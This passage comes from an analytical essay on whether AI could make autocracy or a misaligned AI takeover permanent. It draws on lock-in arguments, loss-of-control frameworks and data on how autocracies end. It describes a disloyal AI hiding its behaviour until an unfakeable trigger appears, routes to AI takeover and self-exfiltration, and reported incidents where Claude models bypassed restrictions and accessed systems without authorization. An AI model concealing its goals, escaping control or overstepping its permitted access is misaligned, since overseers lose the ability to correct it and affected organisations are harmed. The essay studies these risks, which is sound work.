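A theoretical result from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, might seem to rule out the whole scheme. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, stay completely isolated and also preserve its original safety standards. Let *S* be the standard and *A*ₜ the state of the agents after *t* rounds of training on their own output. Then

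I(S; Aₜ₊₁) ≤ I(S; Aₜ)

where I is the amount of information that the agents' state carries about the standard. With no outside source to consult, the agents can never regain information they have lost. They also tend to lose more, because each round uses a limited sample of their output, and a rule that happens not to come up in the sample gets no reinforcement.

But the inequality also holds when nothing is lost, as when a computer copies a file perfectly. An institution that kept the founders' original AI could also check its agents against it, whereas Wang and colleagues' isolated agents have no such reference. Their result is therefore a good reason to keep the original and consult it often, and it would be a serious objection to a regime that let its AI systems train one another and discarded the old versions.

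Some disloyal AI systems might hide their disloyalty. Testers could simulate a crisis to see how an AI behaves, but the AI could wait for a signal they couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AI whenever it encounters something that unusual, and using tools that read its internal computations. They think an institution willing to pay for it could more likely than not build AGI that is transparent enough, but they acknowledge significant uncertainty.

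They are least sure of the argument about loyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot show that they have identified every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop all progress and leave its AI systems with little to learn. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think a society that stays stable for a trillion years is probably possible too, and give this at least a 20% chance.

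### Keeping everyone else from interfering

The last part of the argument assumes that one institution already has uncontested military and economic power. Natural disasters would hardly threaten this institution, which could survive many that would leave human survivors struggling. Pandemic pathogens do not infect machines. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled.

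People would find it hard to resist. If AI did all the essential work, a strike would achieve nothing, and people could harm the institution only by actively attacking it. The institution could in principle assign one AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power comparable to a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If the price fell by a factor of 100, the cost would be $7 trillion, which a much richer world could easily afford. They cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade.

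They doubt that a ruler would need to go so far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space outside the institution's control. They are most uncertain about computer security. A centralized world might be open to a single hack that would do much less damage in a decentralized one, because identical guards share the same flaws and can all fall for the same trick. The other exception is aliens, who might be as powerful as the institution, but the models the paper cites suggest that first contact is billions of years away.

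Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also call this part solid, but they discuss how an institution would keep its dominance and say little about how it would gain it. They do not claim that such institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, or that anyone would choose to build one. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they could not alter if they later changed their minds. Perhaps most people would come to similar views about what is good after thinking for long enough. But they also think stability might need much less effort than their scheme involves. The paper is therefore good evidence that a ruling order *could* last, but premise 4 is the stronger claim that AI *would* close the exit routes.

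### Immortal rulers and designed subjects

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates a more than 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion (AI progress that rapidly accelerates itself) will begin within ten years. Many ways of making power last could then arrive in quick succession, though MacAskill is not very confident that they will.

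One way AI could keep a ruling order in place is by making its leader immortal. In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s, or trains an AI that closely imitates it, and then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman identify a problem with this example in their discussion of brain emulations. Human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would look after itself. A Politburo full of Stalins, each wanting to be in charge, might be less stable than the original. An AI that cared about Stalin's rule and not its own would avoid this, but then the AI would be keeping the regime in place and immortality would add little. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also mention Anders Sandberg's estimate that without ageing the average dictator would stay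 in power only about four years longer.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022). He argues that living forever does not give anyone control of the world, as the many competing lineages of bacteria show. Nor does it keep values fixed, since firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. This is a good argument against relying on immortality alone, but it doesn't address checks against a stored original, which no firm or nation has ever had.

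Rulers could also design the people who come after them. MacAskill expects that most new minds will be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses, and that parents may one day choose their children's preferences too. He thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship are much more likely to support it sincerely than to hate it secretly, as people usually imagine, because the regime would have made them that way. It would then not need to watch them, though it would first have to survive its early decades among people it had not designed. If moral progress depends partly on new generations questioning their parents' beliefs, even a free society might stop making progress if it designed its children to agree with it.

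Someone who could edit their own mind could lock in their values. A zealot might choose to be unshakeably certain of a religion, or to always want to obey a teacher. Such a preference would tend to persist because the person would no longer want to undo it. A dictator afraid of becoming lenient could do the same. This would remove the ability to relent, which the dictator in the earlier test case has but never uses.

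### If rivals remain

These arguments are less convincing if no single power rules the world. Karnofsky's "most important century" essays used lock-in to argue that this century could shape billions of years. In a follow-up, *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he calls that discussion "pretty hand-wavy". Technology could remove many causes of change, such as ageing, new generations, disorder and natural disasters, but he sees no particular reason to think that it would stop societies from attacking one another. He is "far from confident" about the whole argument.

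MacAskill suggests that defence might become much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody found a way past them, but once people had discovered every important technology, no new weapon would overturn the balance. Space could strengthen the effect, because if nobody could conquer a defended star system, whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. Rival countries might also build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do.

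All of these are guesses about technology that doesn't exist. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if immortal institutions with conflicting values kept fighting, and suggested that natural selection might then shape the future. Karnofsky considers something similar and thinks the result might be unpleasantly predictable, since constant competition could fill the galaxy with whoever was most aggressive and hard-working. War could then overthrow one regime after another without making anyone free. The third level of recovery requires that fallen rulers be replaced by a society that can correct its course.

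Attempts to prevent lock-in could also cause it. MacAskill proposes that humanity reflect for a long time before making any irreversible choices, with rules that limit competition in the meantime. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce those rules might lock in its own values. Hanson also doubts that a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and thinks no other route to one lasting power comes close to working.

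### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need any of these technologies in finished form when it took power. In MacAskill's example, a world government that is fairly sure of staying in office for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses the 20 to secure 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could come long before anyone had the means to rule forever. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) adds that a regime could deepen its control in the same way, at first only keeping itself in office and later fixing particular laws or values, without ever having had a long-term plan.

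A regime with a constant 3% chance of falling each year has a 0.97ᵗ chance of lasting *t* years. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 17 trillion.

Now divide time into periods of 10, 20, 40, 80 years and so on. After *n* periods, 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years have passed. If the regime has a probability *p*ₖ of falling in period *k*, its chance of surviving all *n* periods is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

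The thousandth year falls in the 7th period and the millionth in the 17th. With a 10% risk in every period, the chance of lasting a million years is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. The table compares this with other patterns of risk. All the percentages are invented, since MacAskill gives none. For the doubling periods, the figures are the chances of surviving to the end of the 7th or 17th period.

| Chance of falling | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years | Never falls |
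|---|---|---|---|
| 3% every year | 1 in 17 trillion | Practically zero | 0% |
| 10% in every doubling period | 48% | 17% | 0% |
| 10% in the first period, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 77% | 70% | 0% |
| 10% in the first period, halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 30% in the first period, halving each time | 51% | 51% | 51% |

A regime has some chance of never falling only if the risks in all its future periods add up to a finite number. Risks that halve each period, such as 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, add up to 20%. If the risk is instead 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the sum grows without limit. A regime facing those risks is certain to fall eventually, but it has a 70% chance of lasting a million years first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat millions of years as long enough for lock-in, so by their standard this regime would probably count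 as locked in.

These patterns assume that a regime can greatly reduce its risks. A 10% risk over the first ten years is about 1% a year. For the risk to stay at 10% in the 17th period, which lasts 655,360 years, the yearly risk has to fall to about 1 in 6 million. If the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000.

Any risk that the regime cannot reduce matters a lot over such long times. The regime whose risk starts at 10% and halves each time might also face a constant 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a hidden flaw brings down all its AI systems together. That would hardly change its chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would cut its chance of lasting a million from 81% to about 1 in 27,000. The shared flaws that Dai describes therefore matter much more than random errors. A regime can make random errors as rare as it likes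 by adding copies, but it may not be able to reduce the risk from a flaw it doesn't know about.

Hanson suspects that the risk might even rise with age. Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* notes that software, legal systems and firms become more tangled and harder to change as they age, and that empires seem to rise and then fall. It also cites a 2023 study that found premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Competition usually replaces old firms and software with new ones, but a world government would have no competitors.

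Software becomes harder to change largely because people keep adapting it to new machines and new demands. A regime might escape this decay by stopping all change in the world around it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe such stagnation as an extreme option. The regime would have to do without new technology and, unless it could already leave Earth, would eventually end with the planet. A regime that wanted to keep growing could periodically rebuild its systems from the stored original, but it would still have to adapt them to a world the original was not designed for.

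The rulers' own wishes might also change. A commenter on *Bootstrapping to viatopia* observed that MacAskill's example seems to hold the rulers' motives constant while their power grows. Somebody has to keep deciding to secure the next period of rule, even after 300 years. MacAskill answers that people with almost any values want to keep the power to act on them, which is reasonable for most rulers. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would also have a selfish reason to stay in power. But a ruler with no rivals left might lose interest in control, or come to think that the subjects should have more say.

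A regime could also change a lot without its subjects becoming freer. No group has stayed the same for thousands of years, and a ruling group with AI might not either. MacAskill cares more about whether values last than whether a particular ruler or regime does, and he allows for values that change in a way the founders set. An autocracy could change its ideology, capital and ruling family many times without ever letting anyone outside the government make a decision.

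If a regime's risk of falling drops as quickly as MacAskill's example suggests, the regime is most likely to fall when it is young. When the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, about 19% of regimes eventually fall. Nearly nine in ten of those fall within the first 70 years, when many people who remember life before the regime would still be alive.

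## Whether a takeover by misaligned AI could be undone

Premise 3 is that a misaligned AI that took over would be able and motivated to stay in control. Backup copies and checks against a stored original could preserve such an AI's goals about as well as they could preserve a dictator's. But these methods matter only if the AI has already defeated everyone else and wants to keep ruling. Some takeover attempts would fail, and some that succeeded might not last.

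### Why a takeover might last

A plague fades and does nothing to stop survivors from digging wells or developing a vaccine, but an AI with goals would keep acting. Whatever its goals, it could not achieve them after people had switched it off, so it would have reason to expect resistance and prevent it. AISafety.info adds that the AI would have a reason to kill people because they might build a second powerful AI to compete with it. If the AI gained strength faster than its opponents, it would also become harder to remove every year, whereas after a plague each good harvest makes the next year easier.

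A takeover could be irreversible even if the AI's rule was short. An advanced AI might change the atmosphere or use the Earth's surface for building material, and people could die out as a side effect. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than the asymmetry claim requires, because an AI that killed everyone would not have to rule forever for the loss to be permanent.

### What has to be true

Powerful AI would not necessarily disempower people, because one party can gain the ability to do things without anyone else losing it, as Bales (2024) points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. For example, someone who cures cancer gets rich, and other people get healthier. People would lose power if AI used its abilities to control them, took resources they needed, or came to make the decisions that shape civilization. Bales calls the loss of influence over those decisions "disenfranchisement",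 and this loss matters most for the third level of recovery.

An AI takeover can last only if the AI has goals that still give it something to do centuries later, is more capable than people and all the tools they control, and has no rival of similar strength.

Bales illustrates the point about goals with a stock-trading system. If its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, then controlling more of the world nearly always helps. If its goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute, it has little reason to control civilization, and none to go on doing so for a century. Bales leaves open whether AI systems will develop the broader kind of goal. Even narrow goals would not guarantee safety, because a coalition of systems with such goals might seize control and share the benefits if doing so were easy enough. A large number of these systems might also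 push people aside without any of them aiming to.

Arguments that an AI takeover would be permanent often assume an AI that wants unlimited resources, far outclasses humans and does best by using force. Bales doubts that force would always be the best method, since war harms even the winner and nations often gain more by trading. An AI would also have little reason to control people unless it needed their labour or feared their resistance, and an AI strong enough to control them might do neither. Bales is unsure whether there is a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is capable enough to control people but still needs or fears them. A more capable AI might ignore people, although if it wanted unlimited resources it could still ruin them by taking what they need to live.

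Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if these assumptions hold, but finds the arguments for them speculative and the matter unsettled. Most of these doubts are about whether AI would take over at all. They matter less once it has, because a takeover would be evidence about what kind of AI was responsible. Suppose that one advanced system in ten has unlimited goals, and that 20% of those systems eventually seize control, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Takeovers would be rare, but about four in five would be by systems with unlimited goals, which have a reason to keep control.

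### "Extremely costly" or "impossible" to reverse

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If control can be regained, governments need plans for containing the AI, removing the threat and rebuilding. If it can't, only work done beforehand is useful. Gruetzemacher expects the loss of control in these cases to last indefinitely, though not all of them would involve extinction.

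Whether a takeover can be undone depends partly on how capable the AI is and partly on how deeply it has entrenched itself in the world's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher uses these two features to sort cases in which an AI deliberately works against human control. The prospects in the last column follow from Gruetzemacher's descriptions, which include no probabilities.

| Capability | Entrenchment | Gruetzemacher's name | Prospects for regaining control |
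|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nuisance rogue | Good |
| High | Low | Self-exfiltration window | Fair, but only for a short time |
| Low | High | Swarm of self-replicating agents | Poor for removing every copy, better for limiting the damage |
| High | High | Rogue AI | Very poor, and possibly none |

The "window" is the short period after a capable system escapes its developer's control and before it has any secure infrastructure of its own.

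Preparation might also make it possible to remove an AI that could otherwise never be removed, though only with heavy losses. AI depends on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and Gruetzemacher wants people to keep the means of stopping them. Large power stations would have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass, and robots would stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorization. These safeguards are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligence can't get around, so that people don't have to outwit it.

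The weak point is the people who control the switches, because an AI might persuade them not to act or they might fail to agree in time. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain a danger and that no country could deal with a widely entrenched system alone. The framework also does not explain how anyone would detect the problem, which is a serious gap if there is little time to act.

### Failed and partial takeovers

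An AI too weak to hold power might still try to take it. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks, presumably because it would gain nothing by waiting. Some early takeover attempts might therefore have little chance of success, and people could learn from those attempts.

However, humanity has to defeat every attempt, because a single success is enough for an AI to take over. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the total risk stays below 10%, however many attempts there are. The same arithmetic applies to a regime trying to reach lock-in escape velocity, except that here humanity has to keep lowering its risk of defeat, and would have to do so while AI was getting more capable.

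An AI might also gain control of only part of the world's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher describes three classes of containment. The mildest affects at most a single data centre. The next disrupts networks, closes groups of data centres and disables robots. The most drastic is a widespread shutdown of power and production, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control altogether.

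A worldwide shutdown of that kind lasting more than six months would probably meet Rodriguez's definition of civilizational collapse. People would have stopped the takeover by causing the sort of disaster that the asymmetry claim treats as recoverable. Tools, books and farmland would at least survive, as they would after a pandemic.

Survivors would also have to be sure the AI was gone before turning everything back on. The safest course would be to replace the computers and networks or leave them disconnected indefinitely, but Gruetzemacher thinks people would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had come close to existential. A government strong enough to enforce a long shutdown might also keep its new powers. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power, which is close to the standard set by the third level of recovery.

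Leaders who expect a shutdown to leave billions of people hungry may order it too late or not at all. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare food and medical supplies that could withstand a shutdown. These preparations would make leaders more willing to order one, and would give an AI considering a takeover more reason to believe they would do it.

### Rival AIs

If several AI systems were about equally strong, perhaps none could rule alone. Bales suggests that people could ally with some systems against others, and that even weaker AI on the human side might help make up the difference in strength. An AI facing such opposition might prefer trade to a risky war. But Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely. A country with many partners depends less on peace with any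 one of them.

Rival AIs are a better safeguard against a single permanent ruler than against the loss of human control. They might make a deal that excludes people, and systems trained in similar ways may share unintended goals and so have little reason to fight. If another AI that nobody controls defeats the first, people still won't be in charge. Gruetzemacher sees a similar problem with a proposal to build an AI that hunts down rogue systems, since the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Rival AIs would help people regain their freedom only if people controlled some of them or if the winner's goals included human freedom.

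### AI that gives power back

Bales mentions in a footnote that disempowerment might be temporary. An AI might control people while it needed their work or they could threaten it, then leave them alone once it had become too strong for either to matter. An AI with a limited goal might also stop after achieving it. For example, a system built to end an epidemic might seize hospitals and factories against its makers' wishes, end the outbreak and then no longer need them.

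People might not regain what they lost in a takeover even if the AI then left them alone. Bales imagines AI systems that leave humanity most of the Earth's resources and take over the rest of the galaxy. Human society might be free to correct its course on Earth, which would count as recovery at the third level, but it would have almost no say in what happened elsewhere. If most of the future's expected value lay beyond the Earth, the takeover could still be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition. Human freedom would also depend on the AI systems never finding a use for the Earth.

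An AI's goals might change, especially if it had to build successors and could not align them any better than its makers had aligned it. That would make its rule less stable, but most such changes would give it no reason to hand power back to people.

### The incidents of 2026

Nobody has had to reverse an AI takeover, so the available evidence comes from much smaller events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

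In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these actions minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

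In four earlier and more serious incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. That mistake doesn't fully explain what they did. When researchers later altered one transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater risk of real harm but still attacked.

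Even these four incidents lacked most of what would make a takeover hard to reverse. Each involved a single copy of Claude that kept to its exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other copies or conceal evidence. In some cases, the model tried to stop the task. Claude's persistence in the October cases resembles what the argument for permanence predicts, but Claude was persisting at a short task. The incidents do not show whether people could remove a system that was stronger than they were and had a lasting reason to stay in power. A company can also investigate and publish an incident only if it is still in control afterwards, so the published record would consist of reversible incidents even if irreversible ones were quite likely.

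The absence of takeover attempts is also only weak evidence that AI systems lack lasting goals. A system with such goals would have good reason not to try if it knew it was too weak to win. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such goals, and that a model with them would make a visible attempt only 5% of the time. Seeing no attempt should then lower that chance from 10% to about 9.5%.

The incidents are more informative about detection. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. The company came across that set in August and found an incident from January in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A seven-month delay could decide the outcome if a model is trying to entrench itself, though it may not matter much otherwise.

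METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and it put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's review was fairly light and based only on an internal version of the report.

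A judgement that depends on limited capabilities can go out of date quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they did, experience with today's models would be a poor guide to whether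 people could stop the next ones.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control of the future without any AI seizing it. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that it could happen even if AI systems faithfully served the people or groups operating them. In that case, the loss of control would not be a misaligned takeover, but it might last just as long.

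The loss of human control could begin with jobs. Once AI was cheaper and more reliable, a hospital that let a human perform surgery would look irresponsible, and competition would push employers to leave people out of important decisions even if everyone wished them well. Investors would see less reason to pay for education, and governments would need their citizens less. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Citizens without jobs might become full-time activists competing for state payments, and governments that found ways to sideline them might be more stable than those that didn't. Culture could also drift away from human interests once machines produced much of it and exchanged ideas with one another.

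Duvenaud's main reason for hope is that people would have AI advisers to warn them. But people can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and governments might not let citizens use AI that was good at organising protests against them. Duvenaud thinks it is unclear which forces would win. Some critics of the paper think its scenarios are very unlikely, while others think they are likely but not necessarily undesirable.

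Gruetzemacher calls this process "slow capture". It counts as an accidental loss of control, and so as extremely hard to reverse but not impossible. For such losses, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. These suit sudden failures, but a slow loss of influence might never cross the threshold that triggers one.

The longer misaligned AI stayed in control, the more a country would lose by removing it. Suppose a country would give up as much as 20% of its output to regain control, and that the share it can't produce without AI grows by three percentage points a year. In the sixth year, the country would still accept losing 18% of its output, but by the seventh the loss would be 21% and it would refuse, even though nothing unusual had happened that year. By then, people might also have forgotten how to run a power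 grid or a court without AI.

The case for permanence is weaker here than for a takeover in one respect, because no opponent would be trying to stop people from relearning those skills. A country could pay to keep its engineers and judges in practice. But it might then fall behind countries that didn't, so reversal could require an agreement among rivals who would each gain from breaking it.

Duvenaud expects the slow process to come first and a faster one to follow. Once much of the military was automated and people had little connection to the state, a coup could happen quickly, or some unfamiliar kind of government could quickly take over. By then, people would have lost most of their means of resisting.

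## How autocracies have ended

Premise 4 is that AI would block the ways out of autocracy, which have often worked until now. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts 280 autocratic regimes that existed at some time between 1946 and 2010. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The second count comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg research project that scores countries on how democratic they are. Even if all 92 were among the earlier 280, about two thirds of the 280 would have ended.

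### The exit routes

Nazi Germany fell after 12 years because foreign armies defeated and occupied it. German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, but they failed and the regime fought on for almost ten months. After the war, West Germany became a democracy, but East Germany became a Communist autocracy that lasted another forty years.

The end of Soviet rule began with a succession. Three elderly leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the party then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. To repair the system, he allowed open criticism and contested elections, but these weakened the party's hold on power. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The Soviet Union dissolved by the end of that year, 74 years after the 1917 revolution.

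Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, picked Prince Juan Carlos as his heir and expected him to continue the regime. After Franco died in 1975, the new king instead appointed a reforming prime minister, and a parliament full of Franco's supporters voted for free elections that would end their own power.

Taiwan and South Korea democratized under pressure from societies that had become much richer and better educated. In Taiwan, opposition politicians founded an illegal party in 1986. President Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated it, and in 1987 he lifted martial law after 38 years. In South Korea, huge protests in June 1987 persuaded the military-backed government to accept a direct presidential election. The government's candidate won because the opposition split. Taiwan's ruling party also stayed in power at first, keeping the presidency until 2000. Rulers find it easier to allow elections when they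 have a good chance of winning them. But economic growth does not guarantee democracy. China's economy has grown enormously, and the country is still one of the least democratic in the world.

Portugal's dictatorship, which began in 1926, fell within a day in April 1974 to a coup by junior officers who were tired of fighting colonial wars. In Iran, a revolt overthrew the monarchy in February 1979, when the army declared itself neutral after months of strikes and demonstrations. The Islamic republic that replaced the monarchy is also an autocracy, according to V-Dem.

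Some rulers have lost power by holding a vote they expected to win. General Augusto Pinochet took over Chile in 1973, called a referendum in 1988 on whether he should stay in office, and lost. The Gambia's president, who had seized power in a coup in 1994, lost an election in 2016 and left after neighbouring countries sent troops. The Gambia has since improved more than any other country now moving toward democracy, by 0.41 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 liberal democracy scale.

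### How long regimes last and what replaces them

Geddes and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes after an autocratic leader loses power. Someone from the same ruling group may take over and the regime continues, elected leaders may replace the group, or a different group may set up a new autocracy. About half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

The count of 280 regimes also gives a rough estimate of how long regimes last. If about 70 autocracies held power at any one time (an assumption), the 65 years from 1946 to 2010 contained about 4,550 years of autocratic rule, an average of 16 years per regime. The average would be 14 years with 60 autocracies at a time and 21 years with 90. These figures are somewhat too low because they leave out the years regimes held power before 1946 and after 2010. An average of 16 years means that about 6% of regimes fall each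 year, twice the constant 3% risk in the earlier calculation, which gave a regime practically no chance of lasting a thousand years.

A country's people may have to wait much longer than 16 years for freedom, because another autocracy can replace the one that falls. If each fall has an even chance of producing another autocracy, a country goes through two autocratic regimes on average before it becomes a democracy, which would take about 32 years at 16 years each. One country in eight would go through at least four. Only some of the ways a regime can end lead to a society that can correct its course.

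Autocracies may look more durable than democracies partly because of when they existed. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein, 2026) uses V-Dem data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and finds that this apparent advantage largely disappears after accounting for "historical composition".

Pooling data from different periods can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a calm period 1% of governments fall each year, regardless of type, and 90% are autocracies and the rest democracies. In a turbulent period, 4% fall each year, again regardless of type, and half are autocracies. If the two periods contain equal numbers of governments, the pooled data give autocracies a yearly risk of 2.1% and democracies 3.5%, even though the type of government made no difference in either period.

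Chong and Gradstein also find that political polarization destabilizes democracies more than autocracies. Polarization rises before democracies collapse and falls after countries democratize. They argue that people in an unstable democracy want a stronger central authority, but later turn against the resulting concentration of power.

These results count against the idea that autocracy is naturally permanent. But they describe averages, and the asymmetry claim requires only that some autocracies be permanent. If three of the 280 regimes could never have fallen, the average would hardly have changed. North Korea's regime, for example, dates from 1948 and has already lasted longer than the Soviet Union did.

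### The dispute over U-turns

Researchers who study reversals disagree about how encouraging the record is. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, found that 98 of the 204 completed moves toward autocracy between 1900 and 2022 were reversed, making them "U-turns". The share was 42% before 1994 and 70% afterwards. The published version, which Jezebel's *Study* quotes, raises the count to 102 U-turns. About 90% of these either restored roughly the earlier level of democracy (70 cases) or improved on it (22 cases).

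Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, use the same project's data but reach a much gloomier conclusion. They looked at 21 cases since 1994 in which a country went from democracy to autocracy and back, and report that nearly 90% of the recoveries did not last five years.

Both results can be true because the two teams measured different things. The scores in the table come from V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1.

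| | Nord and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases included | A fall of at least 0.1, then a rise of at least 0.1 that begins within five years of the end of the fall | Only those that went from democracy to autocracy and back to democracy (0.5 or higher) |
| Period behind the main result | Since 1900 | Since 1994 |
| Test of success | The final score is less than 0.1 below the starting score, or is higher | The score drops by no more than 0.05 over the next five years |
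| Follow-up after the recovery | None | Five years |
| Main result | About 90% succeed | Nearly 90% fail |

The difference in follow-up probably matters most. Nord and colleagues compare a country's score before the decline with its score in the last year of the recovery, which is often the highest point it reaches before slipping again. Argentina had three U-turns between 1950 and 1974 that count as restoring democracy to its earlier level. Each time, the army took power again within two years. Bianchi and colleagues would count none of the three as a lasting recovery, because the first peaked at 0.48, just short of democracy, and the other two ended in coups.

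The two studies also include different countries. Of the 98 U-turns in the 2024 version, 54 began in autocracies, where a recovery may mean only a return to milder repression. Tunisia made what V-Dem now calls a "technical" U-turn when elections resumed after President Kais Saied seized extra powers in 2021, although most parties boycotted the elections.

The first test is also more lenient than the second. A country passes the first even if it ends 0.09 below its original score, but fails the second if it regains its full score and then slips by 0.06, even if it is still a democracy.

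The main figure in Bianchi and colleagues' manuscript is that 10.5% of recoveries since 1994 lasted, but two out of 21 is 9.5%. More importantly, five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so nobody could yet know whether they would last. Without those five, 14 of 16 failed, which is still nearly 90%. If all five turned out to last, the failure rate would be 67%. Even the two countries whose recoveries counted as lasting, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

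Bianchi and colleagues find that about 82% of recoveries before 1994 passed the same five-year test. Countries now turn back from autocracy more often than they used to, but those recoveries are much less likely to last.

*U-turns*, a V-Dem policy brief from January 2025, makes it possible to combine the two findings. Since 1994, democracy had broken down in 41 of the 49 completed declines that began in democracies. Democracy returned through a U-turn after 54% of these breakdowns, or about 22, close to the 21 recoveries in the more pessimistic study. If between two and seven of those recoveries lasted five years, only about 5% to 17% of the breakdowns led to a prompt and lasting recovery. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover slightly different years.

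In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) reach a similarly low figure using a stricter standard. They studied 25 countries where elected governments had eroded democracy since 1990. Only four regained their original quality of democracy, and three of those recoveries are too recent to count as sustained.

### Why recoveries fail, and what follows

The old government's appointees often stay in office. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023, but its allies in the presidency and on the Constitutional Tribunal continued to obstruct reform. According to Bianchi and colleagues, removing such people lawfully takes years, while breaking the rules to remove them faster weakens respect for the law.

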